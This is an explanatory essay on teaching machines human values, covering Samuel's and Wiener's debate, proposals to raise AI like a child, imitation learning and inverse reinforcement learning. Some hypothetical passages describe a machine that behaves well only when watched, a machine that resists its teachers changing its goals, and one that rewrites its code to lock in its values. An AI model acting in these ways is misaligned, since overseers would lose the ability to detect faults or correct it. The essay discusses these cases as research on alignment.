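The program learned by comparing its score for a position with the score it got later by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, it had undervalued the position, so it tended to give more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. It replaced features that made little difference with others from the list. For practice it played against a second version of itself, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When the learner won, the second version copied the learner's weights.

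Samuel's program needed 8 to 10 hours of machine play to become better at checkers than he was. Wiener put the figure at 10 to 20 hours in 1960 and at "a day or so" in 1964. He added that Samuel had not been an expert at first and could beat the program again after some more instruction and practice.

This is very fast learning, and once the program was running, it could improve without any human judgements. But it learned only skill. Samuel had fixed the purpose in advance by programming it to treat having more pieces than the opponent as good. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of the piece advantage, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would have kept improving at it.

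Samuel also explained that checkers was suitable for machine learning because it has definite rules, a definite goal and at least one measure of progress known to point in the right direction. He observed that many economically important problems have no definite rules. Most moral problems also lack them, and it is often unclear what would count as progress on these problems. His ten hours therefore don't show how long it takes to learn values.

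### Wiener's levels of judgement

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, thought that even game-playing has levels of learning, and that "each new level demands a study of a much larger past". A simple program applies fixed weights to the current position. A program like Samuel's also uses past games to find better weights. Beyond this, a strong human player judges how much of the past is still relevant, because styles of play change and old games can mislead.

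He gave no figures, and his examples came from games and war, but the idea fits moral learning quite well. A machine could observe at a single dinner that a late guest apologised. It would need many dinners to work out how late is too late, and records from several generations to learn how such customs change. It would also need evidence spanning generations to recognise when one of its own values needed revising.

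This and Turing's snowball effect can both be true. Learning a general principle may take a lot of evidence but then make each later case easier, as in Kleiman-Weiner's model of moral learning. A larger past also doesn't have to take longer to acquire. Wiener pointed out that players can study games they never took part in, so a machine with good records could in principle cover centuries of experience quickly.

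### The human critic

Wiener saw a harder problem in how a machine could measure its own improvement. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he argues that a machine can learn any task that has a clear, objective test of success. Checkers has such a test, since even a child can see who has won. Without one, he says, learning is like the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and winning means nothing.

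Wiener's main example of a task in between was translation. One possible test is to have a machine translate an English text into Danish, have an independent machine translate it back, and check whether the result matches the original. He considered passing this test necessary but not sufficient, and he did not expect linguists to produce a complete set of rules for good translation in the foreseeable future.

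He therefore proposed that an expert translator act as the machine's critic and teach it by exercises, "as a schoolteacher instructs human pupils". Eventually the machine might learn enough to do without the expert, except for an occasional refresher course. The critic could also step in before a translation was finished, by choosing the best of several versions of a sentence that the machine offered. People now do something similar when they compare a language model's answers.

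Wiener's proposal comes closest of these to a method for teaching values. He described the critic as someone "sensitive to human values", and he wanted the same arrangement for medical diagnosis. He also argued that people in a changing world have to reconsider what they are aiming for, and he thought that Marxists and believers in free enterprise were both trying to make the ideas of a long-past period permanent. If he was right, even a machine that had learned its values perfectly in 1964 would keep needing refreshers.

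Wiener did not expect any of this to be quick. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report also from 1964, he said that learning is easier for people than for machines, and that computers are much worse than people at handling data "that haven't yet jelled". Machines have since become much better at this, but his reason for wanting a critic still applies, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good translation however capable the machine is.

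### Whose purposes does a taught machine have?

In his best-known warning, from his 1960 article, Wiener pointed out that a machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it is doing it, so criticism would come too late to be useful. If people can't intervene in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father uses a magic charm to wish for £200. The money arrives as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener thought learning machines would be as literal as the charm. A machine trained on war games might win on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend, unless someone had included the country's survival in the definition of victory.

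Speed therefore has both benefits and risks when teaching a machine values. A machine that learns and acts a thousand times faster than its teacher can also do a thousand times as much harm before the next correction. The teacher can slow it down, but then loses much of the time saved.

Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will of its own. He says any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer supplied.

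This fairly describes Samuel's own program, which learned how to win but didn't choose winning as its goal. But it doesn't answer Wiener's main point, because the monkey's paw has no will of its own either. The father in the story suffers because what he asked for differs from what he wanted, and a perfectly obedient machine could harm its programmer in the same way.

Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind. In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, he called the later fears "largely unjustified" and thought it wrong to blame computers for human failings. He was right that computers had done a great deal of good by then, but he also noted that people used them mainly to store and process information. Experience up to 1981 had therefore hardly tested what happens when a machine learns its goals from people.

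Samuel's account is least convincing for a machine like McCulloch's, which will learn to cheat if it plays against a cheat, although no programmer intended it to. Samuel could reply that the programmer told the machine to learn from its opponents, so the cheating still follows from its instructions. That reply may settle who is responsible, but it doesn't help the programmer foresee what the machine will learn. Neither man could test this, because Samuel's program had a fixed goal and McCulloch's chess players existed only on paper.

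## Could a machine be raised like a child?

Many people since Turing have proposed raising a machine like a child. The argument usually runs like this:

- Children acquire their values from their upbringing.
- A machine with a similar ability to learn could receive a similar upbringing.
- It would therefore acquire similar values.

Whether a machine could be raised like a child depends largely on what "a similar ability to learn" includes. A machine might learn facts and skills as well as any child but respond differently to praise, punishment and affection. The same upbringing could then give it values very different from the child's.

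### The case for a machine childhood

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that praise and blame change a child's goals when they come from someone the child is attached to. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he described a girl called Carol playing with mud. When a fork won't fill her cup, she tries a spoon and learns a better method. When a stranger scolds her, she gets scared and learns to play somewhere else. But when her mother scolds her, she feels ashamed and stops wanting to play with mud. If Minsky was right, a machine would have to form attachments before anyone could teach it goals this way.

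Developmental roboticists build robots that learn gradually by using their bodies and interacting with people. In the late 1990s, Cynthia Breazeal at MIT built Kismet, a robot head that could tell praise from scolding by the speaker's tone of voice and change its expression in response. Breazeal programmed Kismet with a drive to seek company, so the robot didn't learn that drive from spending time with people.

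Other researchers propose to socialise AI by having it treat people's frowns and objections as errors to reduce. It would then pick up the norms of whichever group it joined, without anyone having to list them in advance. But it could learn the group's prejudices just as easily.

The best reason for raising a machine like a child may be that people don't know everything they value. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made this argument on the podcast AXRP (2023) by comparing two ways of copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours exactly but leaves out whatever a camera can't record. Someone who paints a copy gets the colours slightly wrong but may reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them. Pope therefore wants machines to form values, as far as possible, by the same process as people.

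### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this kind of proposal overlooks most of the process. The title of his essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) comes from a science-fiction show in which a captain removes the lever that dematerialises an alien ship and uses it to dematerialise his own. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it controls. In child-rearing, the parents' love and discipline are the levers, and the machinery is what evolution built into the child's brain, which is easy to overlook because nearly every child has it.

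Yudkowsky compares a child shaped by its upbringing to an animal that grows thicker fur in cold weather. Cold triggers the growth only because the animal can sense cold and has a mechanism that thickens its fur in response, so its genes must specify more than those of an animal whose fur is always thick. By the same reasoning, a machine that becomes kind if its parents are kind is harder to build than one that is kind regardless. If a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, loving parents will not change that goal.

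Yudkowsky thought programmers would have to write a response such as teenage resentment line by line, but language models have learned to imitate sullen teenagers from the many examples in their training text. Being able to imitate a teenager doesn't mean a model would react to a real upbringing as one does, so his main point still holds.

Yudkowsky later estimated how much machinery evolution could have supplied, in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation with the writer Scott Alexander. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities (two bits), which makes 750 megabytes. He guessed that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain:

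750 MB × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.5 MB.

The 7.5 megabytes equal 60 million bits, 5,000 times the 12,000 bits a child could get from bare corrections about harming others. Both estimates are rough, and the 7.5 megabytes also cover seeing, walking and everything else the brain does. Even so, parents could be relying on much information that they didn't supply.

### One punishment, two learners

Alexander asked Yudkowsky about a child whose parents punish him for stealing. The child could learn not to steal, or only not to get caught. Most children develop at least some real aversion to stealing, but a few people, such as sociopaths, learn only to avoid getting caught.

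A simple calculation shows how the same punishment can have both effects. Suppose taking a biscuit is worth 1 unit of reward, a punishment costs 5, and the parents notice a theft with probability *p*. Ada is a child who hates upsetting her parents. After a few scoldings, the thought of stealing costs her 2 units even when nobody is watching. Bo is a machine that learns from the punishment but has no such feeling. On average, a theft is worth

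Ada: 1 − 5*p* − 2

Bo: 1 − 5*p*.

At home the parents notice 90% of thefts, so stealing is worth −5.5 to Ada and −3.5 to Bo, and neither steals. At a friend's house the chance of being noticed is 5%. Stealing is now worth −1.25 to Ada but +0.75 to Bo, so Bo takes the biscuit. The parents treat both children the same and see the same good behaviour at home. If the punishment were six times as harsh, Bo would behave at the friend's house too, but would still steal wherever the chance of being noticed was 2%.

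Kindness can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the parents hug whoever confesses. Ada may learn that honesty repairs a friendship. But if Bo's programmers made a hug add more reward than a punishment subtracts, Bo could learn to steal in order to confess.

Some advocates of raising machines like children take good behaviour as strong evidence of good values. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes Richard Loosemore's argument that a machine that was taught certain values, and acts on them in many contexts, probably holds them in all contexts. But a child who behaves well only when watched could pass the same test if the parents were watching each time. The test therefore has to include contexts in which the machine expects bad behaviour to go unnoticed.

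Alexander suggested that children might become like Ada without any special instinct. In his account, young children are bad at stealing and get caught even when they think they won't, so they settle on never stealing and don't test the rule again. Yudkowsky replied that the Soviet Union had tried to train children into a new kind of person, on the theory that people have no innate instincts, and had failed. That failure is evidence that training can't produce every kind of value, but it doesn't show which instincts children have. A bigger problem is that Alexander's explanation depends on the learner being clumsy, and a machine that could already judge its chances of getting caught would find the times when it could steal safely.

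Yudkowsky also cited a well-known reasoning puzzle in which people do badly at checking an abstract rule about cards, but much better when the same rule is about under-age drinking. The usual explanation is that humans have a built-in ability to detect cheats. In comments on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answers that the drinking rule is just more familiar. One commenter tried the puzzle on an early language model, which failed the card version ten times out of ten but solved a version about hands on hot stoves nine times out of ten. Nobody had built a cheat detector into the model, and touching a stove isn't cheating. The test was small and informal. It weakens the puzzle as evidence for innate machinery, but it doesn't explain where guilt comes from.

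### Would a machine need human instincts?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a version of machine childhood called "associative value accretion". According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 20*, the machine would start with some mechanism for forming new values as it interacts with its environment, as people seem to do.

Bostrom thought that a simple machine might be unable to represent what its teachers mean by kindness, and that by the time it could, it might be clever enough to stop them from changing its goals. Children don't usually guard their goals like this, which he thought was partly because people don't behave like maximisers of one fixed goal. The reading-group guide includes the question of why we should assume that a machine would.

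Byrnes (2026), in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, thinks the machinery would have to come from people. He gives a formula for a machine whose intelligence works like the brain's:

innate social instincts + life experience = goals and values that favour others.

He uses "social instincts" to mean reactions in the hypothalamus and brainstem that contribute to social behaviour and moral intuitions, as he explains in the next article in his series, on symbol grounding. He argues that experience alone is not enough, because people have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with love and firm boundaries, and this has often ended in terrible injuries. But these animals also lack human language and intelligence, so we can't conclude from these cases that instincts alone make the difference.

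If Byrnes is right, engineers have to understand the instincts before anyone can raise the machine. They might then leave out spite and the lust for power. Byrnes doubts that they will reproduce everything else, and thinks they can realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry responsible for 80% of human social intuitions. But a machine with only part of the circuitry, no human body and perhaps ten times as many simulated neurons would fall outside the range of human variation, so its makers could not assume that what works on children would work on it.

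Byrnes also doubts that parents matter as much as the argument for machine upbringing assumes. In his comments on the Yudkowsky conversation, he says differences between ordinary homes have little effect on how children turn out as adults. Parents can only occasionally ground a child or withhold dessert, whereas a child who enjoys defiant thoughts may reward himself for them hundreds of times a day. Byrnes does think upbringing matters when the differences are extreme, as between distant cultures or in cases of severe neglect.

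Children also keep learning after they leave home, and often settle into whatever suits their new surroundings. Byrnes expects the same of a machine that never stops learning, so the effects of its upbringing could fade. Its early values would matter more if it soon took some irreversible action, or rewrote its own code to make those values permanent.

### Shard theory

Pope and Alex Turner, another AI researcher, think that a few simple rewards and a lifetime of learning could be enough. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, they see a value as something that influences a person's decisions in certain contexts, and they call it a shard. For example, when a friend smiles at someone's joke, her brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After this has happened enough times, she has a friendship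 shard that affects what she does whenever friends are involved.

On this account, no gene has to specify friendship. On AXRP, Pope says that genes store little information about behaviour in the cortex, the part of the brain that does most of our thinking. He thinks people learn mainly by predicting what they will experience next, and that a smaller amount of reward then steers them. Developers train language models in much the same way. Shard theorists can also use this account to answer the fur-coat argument, because one general learning rule can produce many different responses without separate machinery for each. For instance, a program that multiplies any two numbers is shorter than one that works for every pair except 6 and 13.

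The smile example leaves open why smiles are rewarding in the first place. Babies may learn to like them because they come with milk and warmth, in which case simple rewards could be enough. But if babies respond to smiles from birth, shard theory's explanation relies on one of Byrnes's social instincts without saying so. Pope considers Byrnes's work closely related to his own, and they may disagree less about the brain than about how much of it engineers need to copy.

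*Shard theory is it true for humans* raises another objection, that the theory neglects top-down influences on learning. For example, someone who reads about factory farming may stop liking bacon, even though every bacon sandwich she has eaten was delicious.

Yudkowsky objects that evolution spent many generations making sure that human rewards would lead to human values. One commenter on the conversation asks what evidence there is that evolution had to do this. Others point out that engineers could write the 7.5 megabytes themselves, since they already write learning rules, network designs and rewards. That much information is manageable, but nobody yet knows what to write.

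In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri goes further than Pope and argues that training matters more than built-in design for a sufficiently capable AI. He thinks few kinds of mind work well, and that minds which cooperate on a large scale will tend to have decent values. He argues that even octopuses would have reasonably human values by the time they had built a world economy and invented language models. But he expects AI to become dangerous before these pressures have much effect, so he still thinks people have to be good parents to it.

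In the discussion below Viteri's essay, Byrnes imagines a chess program that wanders around a family home until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years. Living in a family home does not give the program a child's upbringing. A program that learned to predict speech would do little better. If the mother said "How are", it would answer "you doing, my sweet child?", but it would never say on its own account that it was hungry. Viteri replies that programmers could fix this with a little design work on how the program interacts with its surroundings. That may be true, but they would then have to build in some of what a child brings to the family.

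Pope doesn't plan to raise a machine either. When the host of AXRP asked why shard theorists weren't recreating human childhoods, Pope said that current training already resembles human learning in the ways that matter, and that experiments near the scale of a brain cost too much. He also thinks some features of the brain would be dangerous in a machine. A person can think privately about ethics and adopt a completely different moral philosophy without anyone else noticing. Pope prefers models that change only when developers train them on text the developers can inspect.

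### What a machine could skip

Even if a machine had the necessary instincts and could be raised like a child, its upbringing might take as long as a person's. Stinson's *Raising an AI Teenager* discusses Ted Chiang's story "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", in which caretakers raise digital creatures from birth to adolescence. One character concludes that it takes twenty years to teach the common sense people gain from twenty years in the world.

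A machine could easily skip some of those years. A person who sleeps nine hours a day spends seven and a half of the first twenty years asleep, so a pupil that never slept would need only twelve and a half. However, sleep seems to help people retain what they have learned, and a brain-like machine might need a substitute. A machine also wouldn't have to wait for a body to grow. But slow growth makes children safer to teach, because a toddler who bites is too weak to do much damage. Teachers of a machine would have to limit its powers deliberately until it had learned not to misuse them.

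Faster hardware could save much more time. Byrnes notes that computer chips operate about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at making the parts work in parallel, the machine would still run 1,000 times faster than a person. It could go through twenty years of experience in about a week.

Human teachers can't speed up to match a machine that learns faster than a child. If its upbringing included 5,000 hours of conversation, these would take about 30 weeks even with people taking turns day and night, so a childhood that would otherwise last one week would take more than half a year. A developer who skipped the conversations would finish long before one who didn't. This worries Byrnes because competition could push developers to skip them whether or not they were necessary.

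He suggests running ten copies of the pupil, each talking to a different person, and merging their learning every hour. This would cut the 30 weeks to three, but people would still have to supply all 5,000 hours. The merged pupil might also learn a little less, since no copy could build on what another had learned in the same hour.

Byrnes would rather have the machine learn mostly by watching people. It could play videos at high speed that people have labelled to show which characters deserve admiration. He cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that adults in most societies rarely teach children directly, and that when they do, it is usually to manage the child's behaviour. Byrnes admits he doesn't know whether the videos would work. Unlike videos, the people around a child react to what the child does, even if the child learns mostly by watching.

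### What copying saves

Human parents have to start again with every child, but a developer can copy a trained machine, including its values, in a tiny fraction of the time it took to train. If the first machine needed 5,000 hours of human attention, making a thousand copies would bring the average down to about five hours per machine. Later improvements also take little teaching time per machine, because teachers can correct one copy and then replace the rest with copies of it.

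Copying doesn't shorten the first pupil's education, however, and earlier attempts to raise one may fail. Turing expected early child machines to turn out badly, and Byrnes also expects many rounds of training. If nine attempts fail before the tenth succeeds, and each takes 5,000 hours, the total is 50,000 hours, or 50 for each of the thousand copies. Somebody also has to find out which attempt succeeded, and as Bo's parents discovered, good behaviour at home isn't enough to show that.

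Copying also changes how errors spread. Suppose each upbringing has a 2% chance of producing a machine that learns only to avoid getting caught. If people raised a thousand machines separately, about 20 would have this fault, and the other 980 could help catch them. If people raised one machine and made a thousand copies, there would be a 98% chance that none had the fault and a 2% chance that all did. The expected number of faulty machines is 20 in both cases, but if the fault occurs in the copied machines, there are no good ones to help catch it.

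Copies of a trained machine would stay identical only if they stopped learning. If each kept learning in a different home or office, their values could drift apart, and testing one would reveal less and less about the others.

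## What can a machine learn about values by watching people act?

Byrnes hoped that a machine could learn mostly by watching people, which would save its teachers thousands of hours of conversation. A machine can copy what people do (imitation learning), or it can infer what they are trying to achieve and pursue that, perhaps by other means (inverse reinforcement learning).

### Why copied behaviour drifts

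The simplest kind of imitation is behaviour cloning, in which the machine learns to predict an expert's next action from a record of situations and what the expert did in each. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how this can fail even when the predictions are good. The machine's actions affect which situations it meets next, so one mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow and makes more mistakes.

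If the machine errs with probability ε in the situations an expert meets, it can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes on average in a task of *T* steps. Suppose a driving program gets one decision in a thousand wrong and a journey takes 100 decisions. It makes 0.1 mistakes per journey on average if it recovers immediately from each one, and about five if every decision after its first mistake is also wrong. Doubling the length of the journey raises these figures to 0.2 and about 19.

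A machine that learned manners this way would have a similar problem. If it copied a very considerate person, it would see few apologies, because she rarely has anything to apologise for. So it would learn little about what to do when it offended someone itself.

Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger, lets the learner act and then asks the expert what she would have done in each situation the learner got into. The learner adds her answers to its examples, trains again and tries again. If the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to *T*. But the expert has to keep answering questions, so the learner is no longer learning just by watching. The mothers in Dahl's recordings also responded to situations the child had created.

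Plain copying may not be as bad as this suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied copiers that were penalised heavily in training for giving a low probability to what the expert actually did. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the copier uses a single rule throughout that is flexible enough to match the expert's, the copier's losses grow only in proportion to the length of the task, without any questions to the expert. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copier did no worse on longer tasks, relative to the reward available.

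*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations don't help. These are worst-case results. Foster's walking robot also had continuous actions but showed no such growth.

### From actions to aims

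Even a machine that copies an expert perfectly has no guidance for situations in which nobody has seen the expert act. Economists have the same problem when they try to predict the effects of a new policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had very high taxes on new cars. Past behaviour could not show directly what Danes would do if the tax were much lower. Economists therefore used Danes' choices under the high tax to infer what they wanted from a car, then simulated what they would do under other taxes.

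Inverse reinforcement learning applies this idea to machines. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with the behaviour and looking for the reward.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a method of learning from demonstrations. They assume that the reward in a situation *s* is a weighted sum of *k* known features:

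*R*(*s*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*) + *w*₂φ₂(*s*) + … + *w*ₖφₖ(*s*).

For a driver, one φ might record whether the car has just hit another and a second whether it is in the right-hand lane. The weights *w* are what the machine doesn't know. It proceeds as follows:

1. Measure how much of each feature the expert accumulates in the demonstrations, counting later moments less than earlier ones.
2. Choose some behaviour at random and measure its features in the same way.
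3. Find the weights that make the expert look better than every behaviour tried so far, by the widest possible margin.
4. Use reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour for those weights, and add it to the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no choice of weights gives the expert an advantage of more than ε.

By then, the machine can mix the behaviours on its list so that it does almost as well as the expert under *any* weights, including the true ones. It can therefore act well by the expert's standards without learning what those standards are.

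Abbeel and Ng also calculated how many demonstrations, *m*, are enough:

*m* ≥ 2*k* / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2*k*/δ).

Here δ is the acceptable risk that the method fails, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Total reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so ε(1 − γ) is the machine's shortfall as a share of that maximum. With ten features, a shortfall of 10% and a 5% risk of failure, about 12,000 demonstrations are enough. Halving the shortfall raises this to about 48,000, because random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. Doubling the number of features instead raises it to about 27,000, and cutting only the risk of failure, to 0.5%, raises it to about 17,000. The number of possible situations doesn't appear in the formula, so a more complicated world doesn't require more demonstrations if a few features still capture everything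 the expert cares about.

The formula gives a number that is always enough, but in practice the machine may need far fewer. Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a driving simulator with 15 features. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which included avoiding collisions and hitting as many cars as possible. The machine learned to imitate every style, although a person chose the best of the behaviours it found. Like McCulloch's chess player, the method learns bad values as easily as good ones.

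Two of the other styles had the same rate of collisions for different reasons. One driver left the road and came back to hit cars, while the other stayed in the middle lane and ignored them. The machine gave collisions a weight of 0.108 for the first driver and 0.009 for the second, so it came close to distinguishing malice from indifference. But Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory doesn't guarantee that the weights are right.

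Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps has since used the method to infer travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, including how they weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. But people have to choose which features the machine measures. If the driving features had included lanes and collisions but not whether pedestrians were frightened, no number of demonstrations would have taught the machine to give that any weight.

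### Allowing for imperfect people

Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal, but people sometimes take the wrong turning. Most later work therefore uses a noisy-choice model:

P(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*)).

P(*a* | *s*) is the probability that someone in situation *s* takes action *a*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and chooses well afterwards. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get a probability we divide the expression to its right by the sum of that expression over all available actions. β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If one of two actions is better by 1 unit, she chooses it 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and over 99% when β is 5.

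Economists had used a formula of the same form to model choices that depend partly on things an observer can't see. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brian Ziebart and colleagues (2008) developed a related formula for whole sequences of actions, to handle noisy and imperfect records of real driving.

The model works well for occasional slips but badly for habits. Suppose a smoker wants to quit, and not smoking is worth 1 unit more to her than smoking. If β is 1, the model predicts that she will smoke 27% of the time, compared with 73% if she preferred smoking by the same amount. Each cigarette therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers smoking by *e* ≈ 2.7. After ten cigarettes in a row, the odds have grown by a factor of about 22,000, and the machine will assign a probability close to zero to her wanting to quit.

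### One walk, several explanations

A machine can also go wrong when the person makes no mistakes at all. Suppose Rosa passes a lawn every morning. Walking across it would save her ten seconds, but she goes round on 95 mornings out of 100. Let each second be worth 1 unit to her, and let β be 0.2. According to the formula, going round must then be worth 15 units more to her than crossing, since

1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 × 15)) ≈ 95%.

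Crossing saves her 10 units of time, so something else about it must count against it by 25. Several combinations of wishes and beliefs give exactly this amount.

| What Rosa wants | What she believes | Cost of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy grass (damage costs her 25) | Crossing is certain to damage it | 25 |
| Clean shoes (mud costs her 50) | There is a 50% chance of mud | 0.5 × 50 = 25 |
| To avoid a fine (which costs her 250) | There is a 10% chance of a fine | 0.1 × 250 = 25 |
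| A longer walk (worth 25) | The path round is longer | 25 in lost pleasure |

Watching more mornings like these won't help, because every row predicts the same behaviour. Watching on mornings when the grass is dry might help. If Rosa cares only about her shoes, she will cross on 88% of the mornings when she knows the grass is dry. But the machine has to know whether she knows, because if she hasn't noticed the dry weather, she will keep going round and look as if she cares about the grass.

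Inferring the cost of crossing also requires a value for β, because a careful person with a mild preference can act just like a careless person with a strong one. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.2, meaning the person chose less carefully, the same behavior would imply a cost of 40.

Knowing one part of the explanation helps the machine infer the others. If Rosa says that she expects mud half the time and doesn't mind anything else about crossing, the machine can work out how much she dislikes mud. The difficulty remains when the machine knows none of the parts. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, which Rawat and Rust describe as a basic challenge for both economics and machine learning.

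### Values or mistakes?

Another explanation fits Rosa's behaviour. Perhaps she loves walking on grass, so crossing is worth 15 units *more* to her than going round, but she reliably does the opposite of what she wants. With β = −0.2, the formula again predicts that she goes round on 95% of mornings.

People would dismiss this at once, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone gives a machine no reason to. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which says what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases and errors. Her behaviour π is the result:

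*p*(*R*) = π.

The machine observes a person's behaviour, π, and has to infer both the person's reward function, *R*, and the planner, *p*, that turns this reward into behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and output π.

More observation can't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine can already predict what the person would do in every situation, so watching her further would add nothing. The machine could still fail to identify what she values.

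When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Two of the simplest explanations of Rosa's behaviour are that she wants nothing and just happens to act this way, and that at each moment she wants to do exactly what she does. Neither is much longer than a description of the behaviour itself, but they are no use to a machine trying to help her.

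They also prove that every explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. If (*p*, *R*) fits the behaviour, so does (−*p*, −*R*), in which the person wants the reverse but acts to get the opposite of what she wants. Adding the minus signs makes the explanation only a few symbols longer. A machine that chose the wrong explanation would work against everything she wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that a sensible explanation must be more complicated than the useless ones, but this claim is less well supported, and they call it a conjecture. A sensible explanation has to say which actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, people offer different prices for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that describing such details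 takes a lot of extra information, and that people disagree about what is rational.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a hand that only one pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and think that, on the odds, her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means her hand is worse. She would call in either case, even though her wishes are opposite. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see which calculation she made, but because she is human, we would first have to know what the activity in her brain represents.

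### Assumptions that help

People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. A machine would need these assumptions too, and it can't learn them from behaviour alone. It might learn them from what people say about each other's motives and mistakes, but it would then be learning from more than watching people act.

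Programmers can also supply some assumptions. Owain Evans and colleagues wrote a program that assumes people may have particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the immediate future, and infers those biases together with their preferences. Such a program could attribute ten cigarettes in a row to a single weakness. Other researchers start with the noisy-choice model and let the program adjust it to fit people who make systematic errors. Both methods assume that people are at least trying to get what they want, which rules out the possibility that Rosa always does the opposite.

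Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person can depart from the standard models of behaviour before the machine draws faulty conclusions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the errors and found that a very slightly wrong model of human behaviour can lead to a very wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better psychology would produce better inferences. The two results are compatible because the second relies on conditions that the first does not assume, so it matters a great deal whether real people meet those conditions.

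*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) questions the whole approach because the approach assumes that people have a fixed reward to discover. On this theory, people construct their preferences from memories, the social situation and their sense of who they are. Even acting rationally is a norm that they learn from others. Rosa may have no settled view about lawns and just do what people like her do in a place like this. If so, a machine should study her town's customs as well as her walks. The problem of mistakes would remain, because people sometimes regret following a custom, and the machine would have to work out which customs they would want it to follow.

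### When the person is trying to teach

So far, Rosa has been acting without thinking about the machine. If she knows it is learning from her, she can choose actions that show it more about her values.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes learning values from behavior as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot learns to serve her wishes rather than adopt them, so if it sees her making coffee every morning, it learns to bring her coffee, not to want any itself. Both do better when the robot understands her, which gives her a reason to teach it and the robot a reason to learn.

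In the paper's main example, a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she picks the best immediate option, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this kind of behaviour will conclude that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1.

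A demonstration designed to teach can therefore convey more than an expert performance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on 500 random sets of rewards, with a simulated robot that learned to navigate a grid. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other squares. An instructive demonstrator also visited other good areas, and the robot did better on every measure. The robot learned most when it expected the demonstrator to be somewhat imperfect, because a robot that expected perfection could not distinguish between the many sets of rewards that would have led to the same path.

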